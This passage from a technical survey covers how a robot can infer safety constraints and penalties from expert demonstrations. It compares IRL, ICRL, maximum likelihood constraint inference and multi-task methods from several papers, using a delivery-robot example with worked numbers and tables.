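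Proposition 1 of Lindner and colleagues states that in some CMDPs, every reward function IRL could infer has unsafe optimal policies. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, each with its own cost, and may take each action at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2. Any reward that makes this policy optimal values the actions equally, so always taking the same action is also optimal, even though it breaks a limit. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and here every deterministic policy is unsafe.

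Many IRL algorithms do not leave ties open. *Maximum entropy IRL*, a widely used version, adds a bonus for randomness so that a single random policy is best. If the bonus has a weight of 1, an agent crosses on exactly 30% of trips when the short route is worth about 0.85 less than the long one, which matches the guides on the original task. But if the long route then loses 1 in value, the same agent crosses on 54% of trips, because the reward function does not encode the 30% limit.

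### When two tasks share a rule

Designers may have demonstrations from several tasks with different rewards but the same safety rule. Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues shows that there may be no single penalty that accounts for the caution in all of them, even if the designers know every task's reward.

Two tasks have the same 30% limit on crossing, but the short route's reward is 1 higher than the long route's in the first task and 2 higher in the second. The guides cross on 30% of trips in both tasks, because each crossing increases their reward and the rule allows no more. A penalty explains a mixture of routes only if it exactly cancels the gain, so the first task requires a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 2. The table gives the best policy for a robot under each possible penalty.

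| Shared penalty | Short route gains 1 | Short route gains 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Always cross | Always cross |
| Exactly 1 | Any mixture | Always cross |
| Between 1 and 2 | Never cross | Always cross |
| Exactly 2 | Never cross | Any mixture |
| More than 2 | Never cross | Never cross |

No row permits a mixture in both tasks. This rules out a single penalty only because the limit is above 0. As the last row shows, if the guides never crossed in either task, any penalty above 2 would explain their behaviour in both.

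Kim and colleagues reply that the result does not apply to their method, because they scale the learned cost differently for each task. Their algorithm looks for one cost function c, shared by all tasks, and a multiplier λᵢ for each task i, so that the guides in task i do well on rᵢ − λᵢc. In the example, a crossing cost of 1 in both tasks, with multipliers of 1 and 2, explains how both groups of guides behave.

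The reply is correct, but it supports the case for constraints. Kim and colleagues say that Proposition 2 shows why simply applying IRL to the combined data is not enough. The cost function carries over between tasks, but the multiplier has to change with the reward. The designers don't need demonstrations to find the multiplier for a new task, since a Lagrangian method can adjust it until the robot meets the limit.

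Even with separate multipliers, the algorithm needs a limit on expected cost to determine how often the robot crosses. With λ at exactly 1 in the first task, never crossing and always crossing are equally good, as under Proposition 1. For a single task, Kim and colleagues set the limit to the expert's expected cost, which is 0.3 here. Their constrained training then returns an equal mixture of the policies from all its rounds, which can cross on about 30% of trips even if each policy always crosses or never does.

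Lindner and colleagues also tested IRL on small grids where the agent could visit certain cells only so often. They tried three ways of using it:

- They inferred a separate reward from each demonstration and added the average to the reward for the new task.
- They inferred a separate reward for each demonstration together with a penalty shared by all of them.
- They supplied the true reward for each demonstration and inferred only the shared penalty.

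None of the three methods produced safe policies in results averaged over 100 random seeds, even when the grid and the type of task stayed the same. The researchers' own method, which allows only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour, was safe throughout. But they drew the limits at random, and most were above 0, where the two propositions pose a problem. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about rules that experts never break.

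### Using IRL to find a constraint

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that plain IRL infers constraints as well as ICRL, and sometimes better.

Their argument starts from the three nested searches in ICRL. The outermost search is for a cost function, the next for a multiplier λ, and the innermost for a policy. If the algorithm can choose any positive multiple of each cost function c available to it, the search for a multiplier adds nothing, because λc is already a candidate. The algorithm can learn a cost of 1.5 for crossing instead of a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5. The two remaining searches are ordinary IRL with a known reward and an unknown term subtracted from it.

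The argument requires a cost function with no upper bound. Earlier ICRL methods often used a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so it couldn't absorb the multiplier. Without the bound, the theoretical guarantees of Kim and colleagues no longer apply, because they assume a bounded set of cost functions. Hugessen and colleagues answer that these guarantees often don't hold for large neural networks anyway.

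The experiments used five simulated robots (Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum), mostly with a rule that forbids part of the track. The two measures were the share of runs with at least one violation and the reward collected before the first violation. Each method trained for five million steps with each of five random seeds. The main comparison was with MECL, a standard ICRL method that uses a Lagrangian.

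Their basic version of IRL broke the rule less often than MECL, a statistically significant difference on three of the four summary statistics. It also tended to earn more reward, though not always significantly more. An improved version earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement came from one change. Instead of clipping the learned cost to a fixed range, they penalised the network for assigning any cost to the expert's behaviour.

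Earlier work had suggested that ICRL handles flawed demonstrations better than IRL. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on Half Cheetah with data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's runs broke the rule. Both the improved IRL method and MECL kept violations close to zero. The improved IRL method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An older IRL method, GACL, earned no reward before its first violation.

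These results are good evidence that, for a single task and a rule that experts normally follow, the extra search for a multiplier brings no visible benefit. They don't show that IRL is better in general. The new methods used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from MECL, and when the researchers tried to rebuild ICRL on their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between seeds, and in two of the five environments none of their methods was clearly better than MECL.

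This is compatible with the findings of Lindner and colleagues, because the two groups studied different situations. Hugessen and colleagues evaluated each policy on the task from which they had inferred the cost. They also advise against reusing the learned cost as a fixed penalty. The designers should instead put it into a CMDP for the new task and let the training algorithm find a new multiplier. For the robot, they could use IRL to infer a cost of 1.5 for crossing and still set a limit of 0, so the roadworks would not lead the robot to enter the work area.

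### Learning the task and the constraint together

All of this relies on a known reward, except some of the methods Lindner and colleagues tested. If the designers don't know what the guides were trying to achieve, they can use IRL to infer one overall reward and then split it into a task part and a constraint part. Jang, Song and Park (2023) do this in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*.

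An overall reward can be split into a task reward and a constraint penalty in more than one way. Overall rewards of 8.5 for the short route and 9 for the long route could come from task rewards of 10 and 9 with a penalty of 1.5 for crossing, or from task rewards of 8.5 and 9 with no penalty. The method of Jang and colleagues searches for the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the rest as the constraint. Without further restrictions, the task reward would explain everything and leave no constraint.

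The designers therefore have to specify in advance which features the task reward may depend on. If it may depend only on travel time, it has to rank the short route above the long one, so the guides' avoidance of the short route must come from the constraint. Choosing the features takes less knowledge than writing down the reward, but a poor choice makes the learned constraint include part of the task or the learned reward include part of the constraint.

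Jang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In the first, a robot had to move an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. In the second, an agent had to follow a wall at a set distance, and in the third, it had to wipe a curved surface with enough force. The method learned from 32 demonstrations in each environment. The researchers then trained new policies with the learned cost as a constraint and set the limit at the highest cost of any single step in the demonstrations.

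The tray task had 6,000 test cases with three types of object, and a run succeeded only if the robot reached the goal without a violation. The new method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. It beat the next best method, a version of ICRL, by as much as 72% on two objects that were not in the demonstrations. The researchers gave that version of ICRL a task reward, so a method can still learn a poor constraint even when the reward is provided.

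A further test suggests why. The other methods' constraints correlated strongly with the true task reward, which means they had picked up parts of the original task, while the new method's constraint was almost uncorrelated with it. A constraint that partly measures progress towards the old goal will interfere when the robot has a new one.

The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one. But the tray demonstrations came from a policy the researchers had trained with a hand-written constraint. Human experts are less consistent, and their goals may not fit the features designers choose.

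### When a penalty is the better description

The guides would sometimes break the rule for a good enough reason. They might cross the work area with urgently needed medicine, just as a driver may break the speed limit in an emergency. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, want agents to learn such trade-offs. They use "soft constraint" for what this report calls a penalty, where violations are allowed but each one lowers the agent's reward.

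MESC-IRL starts from a known reward and uses maximum entropy IRL to find the penalties that make the demonstrations most likely. It can attach a penalty to an action, a place or a feature of the situation. The penalties are in the same units as the reward, so an agent can weigh the two directly against each other.

For this purpose, it helps that a large gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose medicine raises the value of the short route to 15 while the long route stays at 9, and the guides cross. They had already turned down a gain of 1 and have now accepted a gain of 6, so the penalty lies between 1 and 6. A constraint with a limit of 0 can't explain the crossing. Demonstrations can narrow the penalty to a range like this only if they include cases where the expert thought breaking the rule was worth it.

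Glazier and colleagues tested the method on grids with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 4 for each straight step and a penalty of 50 for each violation. A violation would be worthwhile only if it saved the agent more than a dozen steps. The experiments therefore test rules that are close to absolute, and give little evidence about mild penalties, where the trade-offs are harder to judge.

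Penalties are also hard to compare across environments, because a penalty of 50 means something different where rewards are ten times larger. Glazier and colleagues address this by converting the penalties into probabilities that something is constrained. The conversion discards the exact size of each penalty and keeps only how confident the designers should be that a constraint exists.

### Which one to learn

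The choice depends mainly on what will change after training. If the robot will keep making the same deliveries in the same streets, an inferred reward is usually enough and takes fewer samples to learn, unless the rule allows a fixed share of violations, which a reward function can't represent. If the rewards will change but the rule will stay the same, the designers should learn a constraint. They can still use IRL to fit the cost function, as long as they set a limit and let the multiplier adapt to each new task.

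The choice also depends on what the designers already know. ICRL works best when they can write down the task reward and trust it, since any error in the reward can end up in the constraint. When they can only say what the reward depends on, they can split an inferred reward into two parts. When they know even less, they can restrict the robot to mixtures of behaviour that experts have demonstrated. This requires no reward for the demonstrations but limits what the robot can do.

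It is harder to tell from data whether the rule has exceptions. Guides who always refuse a gain of 1 may be obeying an absolute prohibition or applying a penalty of 2 to each crossing, and more recordings of the same deliveries will not show which. The designers need demonstrations where crossing offers a larger gain, or they can ask the guides. If neither is possible, a constraint is the safer assumption when the harm is serious. Wrongly assuming a prohibition makes some parcels late, but a robot that wrongly assumes a penalty will drive through the work area once the gain is large enough.

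## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations of one task

Suppose the designers have recorded ten deliveries, and the guides took the long route every time. The designers know that the short, long and third routes are worth 10, 9 and 4, and want to find the rule behind the guides' choice. Like all ICRL, the methods for this task assume that high-reward behaviour the expert avoided is probably forbidden, which here suggests that the work area is off limits.

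But experts make mistakes, so a single trip along the long route would be weak evidence of a constraint. To measure how strong the evidence is, a method needs a model of how often experts choose a worse option when nothing forbids the better one.

### How likely the demonstrations are under each rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this model from maximum entropy IRL. The probability that the expert produces a run τ is

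P(τ) = exp( βR(τ) ) / Z

if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 if it does. R(τ) is the total reward of the run. The number β describes how reliably the expert picks better runs. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at a very large β the expert almost always takes the best run. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a run removes it from Z, so every remaining run becomes more likely.

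With β = 1 and no constraint, a guide takes the long route with probability e⁹ / (e¹⁰ + e⁹ + e⁴), or about 0.27. The probability of ten long routes in a row is about 2 in a million. The table shows how this probability changes under each possible rule.

| Rule forbids | Probability of one long route | Probability of ten long routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.268 | 0.000002 |
| The third route | 0.269 | 0.000002 |
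| The work area | 0.993 | 0.94 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A rule against the work area explains nearly all of the guides' behaviour, while a rule against the third route alone explains almost none of it, because guides would hardly ever take that route anyway. Forbidding both explains slightly more than forbidding the work area alone, so the most likely rule forbids both. Scobee and Sastry point out that when any set of states and actions can be forbidden, the most likely constraint is always the one that forbids everything the expert did not do.

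### Adding constraints one at a time

A penalty proportional to the number of constraints can keep the search from adding too many, and Liu and colleagues write the objective with such a penalty. In the example, the log-likelihood is −13.15 with no constraint, −0.07 with the work area forbidden and 0 with both routes forbidden. With a penalty of 1 per constraint, the scores become −13.15, −1.07 and −2, so the search forbids the work area but still allows the third route. However, finding the best set requires comparing every combination of possible constraints, and a grid of 81 cells already has more than 10²⁴ combinations.

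Scobee and Sastry discuss this penalty but use a greedy algorithm instead. Its candidates are simple constraints that each forbid a single state, action or feature of the environment. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

1. For each candidate, compute the probability that an expert who follows the current set would violate it at least once during a run.
2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration violates.
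3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest probability, unless it improves the fit too little, in which case stop.

At the first step, the model predicts that a guide enters the work area with probability 0.73 and takes the third route with probability 0.002, so the algorithm forbids the work area first. This greedy choice is not always the best when several constraints have to work together, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two constraints it adds rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would rule out. The guarantee falls towards 63% for long lists of constraints.

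Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the KL divergence between the recorded runs and the runs the model predicts. In the example, the divergence starts at 1.32. Forbidding the work area lowers it by 1.31, and forbidding the third route would lower it by another 0.007. The algorithm stops when the improvement is 0.1 or less, so it does not forbid the third route. Scobee and Sastry avoid a threshold on the likelihood itself because the likelihood depends on the number of recordings. With a penalty of 1 per constraint, for example, 149 recordings of the long route would be enough for the algorithm to forbid the third route.

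The designers also have to choose β, and setting it too low can lead them to infer a rule that doesn't exist. At β = 0.2, the model describes much less careful guides. Even with the work area forbidden, it predicts that they take the third route on 27% of deliveries, so when none of the ten deliveries uses that route, it looks forbidden too. Forbidding it now lowers the KL divergence by 0.31, well above the threshold, but the guides avoided it only because they are better at their job than the model predicts.

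### What the greedy algorithm found

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid where an agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and a state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, since an agent with that goal would almost never make such a move anyway. Missing the ban is harmless on this task, but an agent using the inferred constraints to reach the top-left corner could break it.

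The number of demonstrations mattered too. With fewer than ten and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many were false.

In the second test, the researchers fitted a reward function to people walking across an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into cells one foot across. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It didn't mark every cell of the obstacle as forbidden, but the cells it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle but could have added more false constraints.

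### Replacing the list of candidates with a neural network

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them, and a legged robot has neither. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same likelihood but replaces the list with a neural network, ζ(s, a). Its output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether action a is permitted in state s. The feasibility of a whole run, ζ(τ), is the product of the outputs at all its steps.

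The network learns by following the gradient of the log-likelihood:

average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the expert's runs − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the current policy's runs

The first term raises feasibility wherever the expert goes, and the second lowers it wherever the policy goes. In the delivery robot's first round of training, feasibility therefore rises along the long route and falls in the work area. When the expert and the policy go to the same places equally often, the terms cancel and learning stops.

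A network with many parameters can still fit a few demonstrations too closely. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a sparsity term:

−δ · Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum covers both the expert's runs and the policy's, and δ is a fixed weight, set to 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. The term pulls feasibility towards 1, so the network forbids something only if doing so improves the likelihood enough. The term has no direct effect on places that neither the expert nor the policy visits. If the policy never tries the third route, that route's feasibility depends on how the network generalises from the other two.

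To train the policy, Anwar and colleagues use 1 − ζ(τ) as the cost and set a limit just above 0. A limit of exactly 0 would leave no feasible policy, because the network's output never quite reaches 1. They use a Lagrangian version of PPO but could use CPO instead, because the inference does not depend on which algorithm trains the policy.

Retraining the policy after every change to the network would take too long, so the method updates the network several times on the same runs. It reweights each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one, and stops updating once the policy implied by the new network has moved too far from the one that produced the runs. In tests on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, both the reweighting and the early stopping were important to the method's success.

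### Results and transfer to other robots

In the first experiment, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile on a rectangular track. The designers wanted it to go around the track, but an agent trained only on the reward stepped back and forth at one tile. The other two experiments used simulated robots, Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both earned reward for distance in any direction, and running backwards was easier for them, but a hidden rule ended the episode if they went more than 3 units behind the starting point.

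Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. The first used an ordinary classifier as the constraint, after training it to tell the expert's runs from those of an unconstrained agent. The second was a variant of GAIL, an imitation learning method, that added log ζ directly to the known reward. Their method and the GAIL variant both reached the expert's level in all three experiments, while the classifier did much worse.

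The methods' results began to differ when the researchers transferred the constraints from Ant to two new robots. Ant-Broken is Ant with two legs disabled. Point is a simple robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise in a circle. Its body has nothing in common with Ant's, so the researchers retrained the constraints on position alone. Only the new method let these robots reach the expert's level. With the other two constraints, the robots never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint, even though that agent's runs ended as soon as it broke the rule. The two constraints had evidently forbidden much of the safe area as well.

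The GAIL variant matched the expert on the original task but failed on both new robots. This is good evidence that such a match is a poor measure of a constraint's quality. The experiment is weaker evidence that the new method finds complicated rules, because the rule was the same straight boundary for every robot.

### When outcomes depend on luck

The formula for P(τ) is exact only if each action has just one possible outcome. Suppose a shortcut runs through a gate that is open one day in ten. The shortcut is worth 20 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut, for an average of 2, so sensible guides take the long route, which is worth 9. If the designers extend the formula by multiplying each run's weight by the probability of its outcome, the shortcut has a weight of 0.1 × e²⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰, or about 49 million, while the long route has a weight of e⁹, or about 8,100. The model therefore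 predicts that guides will nearly always take the shortcut, and when they don't, the algorithm infers a rule against it.

The error comes from treating a lucky outcome as something the guide can choose. *Maximum causal entropy* avoids this by modelling each action separately, given only what the expert knows at that moment. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the future reward averaged over all possible random outcomes. The shortcut's weight is then only e², and the model predicts that guides choose it less than once in a thousand deliveries. Scobee and Sastry left this extension for later work, and McPherson and colleagues made it in 2021. The neural method of Anwar and colleagues still uses the original formula.

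### When the expert breaks the rule

Random outcomes are another problem for hard constraints, because even a careful expert may break a rule by accident. If just one of the ten recordings showed the expert crossing the work area, the demonstrations would be impossible under a rule against crossing it, and the greedy algorithm would discard that rule.

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) infer constraints that the expert has to meet only on average. They fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost function. Any positive limit works, because multiplying the limit and every cost by the same positive number gives the same constraint.

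Their procedure alternates between two steps. The first finds the best policy under the current constraint and adds it to a list. The second changes the cost function to make the lowest cost of any policy on the list as high as possible, while keeping the expert's expected cost within the limit.

Suppose the guides cross the work area on 30% of deliveries, and the designers set the limit at 0.3. At first there is no cost function, so the best policy always crosses. The procedure raises the cost of crossing until the guides' expected cost reaches the limit, which happens at a cost of 1 per crossing. Under this constraint, the best policy crosses on 30% of deliveries, like the guides. If the designers had set the limit at 3, the cost would have been 10 per crossing and the behaviour would have been the same.

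Gaurav and colleagues prove that the exact procedure ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the expert, provided no other policy earns the expert's reward. They explain that every other policy eventually becomes infeasible. The guarantee covers only behaviour on the recorded task, so a cost function that forbids far too much can satisfy it.

The practical version replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies on the list, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. It also gives less weight to runs that resemble the expert's. Otherwise, training would push the cost of the same states both up and down.

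### When the expert is not very good

An expert can also respect the rule but perform badly. The maximum entropy model allows for occasional poor choices through β. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* extends the approach to continuous and possibly suboptimal demonstrations. It uses deep reinforcement learning to model the runs an unconstrained agent would produce, then samples from that model to estimate how often the agent would violate each candidate constraint.

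Consistent ignorance is harder to handle than occasional mistakes. Suppose the guides don't know about an alley that would make the trip worth 9.5. Once the work area is forbidden, the model predicts that they take the alley on 62% of deliveries. They never take it in ten recordings, so the greedy algorithm forbids it as confidently as it would if a sign had banned it. The designers would have to ask the guides why they never took the alley, because the recordings don't show the reason.

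### Why unvisited behaviour ends up forbidden

To learn which places are unsafe, an ordinary classifier would need recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour, but experts provide only safe ones. Forbidding a place that no demonstration visits may reduce the normalising constant Z and doesn't rule out any recorded run, so it never lowers the likelihood, even if the place is harmless.

Methods that use neural networks treat runs from the policy they are training as examples of forbidden behaviour, but many of these runs contain nothing wrong. The robot may follow the long route but keep to the other side of the street, where the guides happened not to walk. Training then tends to lower the feasibility the network assigns to that side, and there is no demonstration that would raise it. Stopping rules and sparsity terms limit this error, but the designers have to choose their strength and can't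 tell from the demonstrations which choice is right.

Multiplying feasibility over a whole run makes the problem worse, as Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. A single unfamiliar step can make the whole run look unsafe, and no later step can undo this. Small reductions in feasibility also compound. If the network gives every step of a 1,000-step run a feasibility of 0.999, the product is only 0.37, so the run has a cost of 0.63 when the limit is close to 0.

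### Treating the policy's behaviour as unlabelled

One remedy is to treat the demonstrations as labelled safe examples and the policy's runs as an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour, rather than as examples of violations. This is *positive-unlabelled learning*, an established machine learning technique for data in which only one class has labels.

Suppose the data for a safe street corner contain 10 visits by guides and 30 by the policy. A classifier trained to tell them apart gives the corner a score of 0.25, which looks unsafe if the designers read it as a probability of safety. A standard correction divides this score by the classifier's average score on behaviour known to be safe. If that average is also 0.25, the corrected probability is 1. In the work area, where guides never go, the score is 0 before and after the correction.

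The correction assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of all safe behaviour. Experts choose behaviour for its reward, so they leave out safe behaviour that earns little reward. If the policy tries the third route, that route scores 0, as the work area does, and dividing by 0.25 still gives 0. The technique can therefore correct the scores of safe places that guides rarely visit, but not of those they never visit.

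### Learning a safe policy without a constraint

Designers who only need a policy for the recorded task can skip inferring the constraint. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a policy to maximise reward while keeping its KL divergence from the expert's behaviour small. They justify this with the bounds behind CPO, which imply that a policy close to the expert's has a similar expected cost. A Lagrange multiplier controls how closely the policy must follow the demonstrations.

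The researchers tested their method, SCOPIL, on a simulated board that an agent tilts to roll a marble into a hole while avoiding a line and a circle. With demonstrations from 40 games, the SCOPIL agent violated the constraints 0.087 times per game, compared with 1.54 for the method of Anwar and colleagues and 1.99 for an agent with no constraint. It earned slightly less reward than either. On a harder board with nine constraints, its violations rose to 1.71 per game, but the researchers did not test the other methods on that board.

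Their 2026 method, SafeQIL, lets the agent depart further from the demonstrations. A discriminator network estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations. The agent earns the task reward in familiar states and incurs a penalty in unfamiliar ones, with larger penalties for less familiar states. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing any action in an unfamiliar state above what it would expect in the most similar demonstrated state. Because the method assesses each state instead of the whole run, an agent that strays can still gain by returning to familiar states.

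The researchers compared SafeQIL with two ICRL methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, people recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard. The first ICRL method is from Anwar and colleagues, and the table shows its results for the setting with the lower cost. The second, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. Each table entry gives the reward followed by the cost, averaged over three seeds.

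| Task | SafeQIL | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by between 30% and 93% compared with the unconstrained agent. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on two tasks and about equal on CarPush, but its rewards on the two car tasks were far below zero, which suggests that its constraints were too conservative. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL balances reward and safety more consistently, although its rewards on both car tasks were also negative. The human demonstrators earned 14.1 and 7.5 on those tasks with zero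 cost, which no method matched.

SafeQIL and SCOPIL also produce no cost function, so the designers can't inspect the rule the robot has learned or use CPO to train a different robot under it.

### Looking for better alternatives near the demonstrations

A more direct remedy is to forbid only behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do this without sending a robot anywhere dangerous. Their method, CF-KKT, uses the expert's recordings to learn a model of how actions change the state. Starting from a recorded state, it uses the model to simulate small random changes to the expert's next few actions. It scores both the changed and the original actions by adding up their reward and an estimate of the reward the agent could get afterwards.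 It then trains the cost network to forbid the alternatives that scored higher than the expert's actions and ignores the rest.

If the expert's run is the best one that respects the constraint, any alternative that earns more when followed by the best permitted continuation must break a rule. Otherwise, joining the alternative to that continuation would give a permitted run better than the best one, which is impossible. The comparison needs an estimate of later reward because a car that drives fast towards a dead end may briefly do better than the expert without breaking any rule.

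CF-KKT also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which must hold at a constrained optimum. If the expert could gain reward by moving slightly in some direction but doesn't, a constraint boundary must be blocking that move. The method can therefore use the expert's runs to learn about where the boundary lies. The exact conditions link every step of a run and made training numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply an approximate version to each step separately.

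The researchers first tested the method on four simulated mazes. They scored each learned constraint by dividing the area it correctly marked unsafe by the total area that was either unsafe or marked unsafe. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from fixed recordings but needs some from policies that may break the rules. For both methods, the researchers marked the 15% of each maze with the highest learned cost as unsafe, so the scores measure how well each method located the danger, but not whether it would have forbidden too much.

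When a planner used the learned constraints to find routes, the share of time in forbidden areas was 4.2% with CF-KKT and 17.4% with ICSDICE in one maze, and 8.0% and 14.0% in another. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE. It learned the constraint from 50,000 steps of expert data, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from other policies. On a version of Ant, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per thousand and the reward rose from 2,265 to 2,449. On three of the five robots, CF-KKT reduced violations but earned a lower reward.

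Designers need much less data when they already know the form of the rule. Zhang and colleagues used a related method to estimate how far back a robot may go. The true boundary was at −3. From a single demonstration, the method placed it at −2.98 for Half Cheetah but at −2.05 for Ant, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. The researchers attribute the larger error to Ant's demonstrations, which fitted the conditions for an optimum less well.

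CF-KKT needs a known reward and a model that stays accurate slightly away from the demonstrations. The proof also assumes an optimal expert, so if the guides didn't know about the alley, the method would still forbid it. But CF-KKT removes the main cause of over-conservative constraints. Any alternative that scores like the short route counts as evidence of a rule, while any that scores like the third route has no effect on the cost network. The designers still don't know whether the third route is safe, and to find out they would need demonstrations of a task that rewards taking it.

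## Using demonstrations of several tasks to find the constraint they share

Suppose a new customer lives beside the third route, which makes it the most valuable route for her parcels. If the guides then take that route, no rule forbids it.

Demonstrations of another task can also show where the danger is. Suppose the work area has a north half and a south half, and the short route crosses both. The guides avoid it, which shows that at least one half is off limits, but not which one. For a different customer, the best route crosses only the north half, and the guides take it. The north half must therefore be safe, so the two tasks together show that the south half is forbidden, which neither could show alone.

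Both inferences assume that the same rule applies to every task. If guides may cross the south half only when they carry medicine, and the designers mix recordings of the medicine trips with the rest, the designers will wrongly conclude that the robot may cross it with any parcel.

### Every better path must break a rule

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The designers have to know how the robot can move and what each expert was trying to minimise, such as distance or time. As in CF-KKT, the single-task method of Zhang and colleagues, any path that the robot could physically follow and that does better on that measure than an optimal expert's must break a rule.

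The algorithm finds these better paths by *hit-and-run sampling*. Starting from the demonstration, it picks a random direction in the space of possible paths, moves a random distance in that direction without leaving the set of better paths, and repeats. After enough steps, the samples cover the set evenly.

Chou and colleagues then divide the map into cells and give each cell an unknown value, 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The recordings and the sampled paths restrict these values:

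- Along every demonstration, the values add up to 0.
- Along every better path, they add up to at least 1.

A standard integer programming solver searches for values that meet all the conditions. In the example, N and S stand for the two halves of the work area. The first customer's deliveries give N + S ≥ 1 and the second customer's give N = 0, so S = 1.

If a path is better than the demonstration but crosses ten unfamiliar cells, it is weak evidence, because it shows only that at least one of the ten is forbidden. That rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations of safe and forbidden cells, the one in which all ten are safe. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample paths that differ from a demonstration at a single point. If such a path is better, the new point must be forbidden, which halves the number of possibilities.

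They illustrated the gain on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there were 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remained as experts demonstrated more tasks.

| Demonstrations | Sets left, from demonstrations alone | Sets left, with better paths added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
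| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. Every better path through one of these cells also goes through the other, so no further task on this grid could show which of them is forbidden.

### Which places are certainly forbidden

Several solutions may fit the data, and the solver returns only one. To find the cells that every solution forbids, the algorithm sets one cell at a time to 0 and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, that cell is certainly forbidden.

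Theorem 1 of Chou and colleagues shows that if the robot moves at most Δx per step, the designers can be certain in this way only about points within Δx of the edge of a forbidden region. To be sure that one point on a better path is forbidden, the designers must know that all the other points on it are safe, so the forbidden point is a single step from a safe one.

A complete outer layer would be enough, because the robot couldn't get further in without landing in that layer. But the algorithm usually finds only part of it. For example, when experts minimise distance, the algorithm learns nothing along a long straight edge, because no path is shorter than the straight line the expert already took.

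The certainty also depends on the designers dividing the map so that the edges of the forbidden region follow the grid lines, and recording a point in every cell that each sampled path crosses. Chou and colleagues ensured only the grid condition in their experiments, and with a simulated car the algorithm marked some safe cells as certainly forbidden.

Designers can fill in the remaining cells by preferring solutions in which neighbouring cells have the same value. With this preference, the algorithm exactly recovered a U-shaped region for a robot with simple movements, but its answers for the cells it filled in were not certain.

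People don't drive optimally, so a slightly faster path than theirs may still be legal. In a test with human driving in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it was more than 10% better than the person's. For smaller improvements, they lowered the probability that the path was unsafe in proportion, down to 0 for a path that was no better. The constraint learned in this test had a larger error than those in their other experiments.

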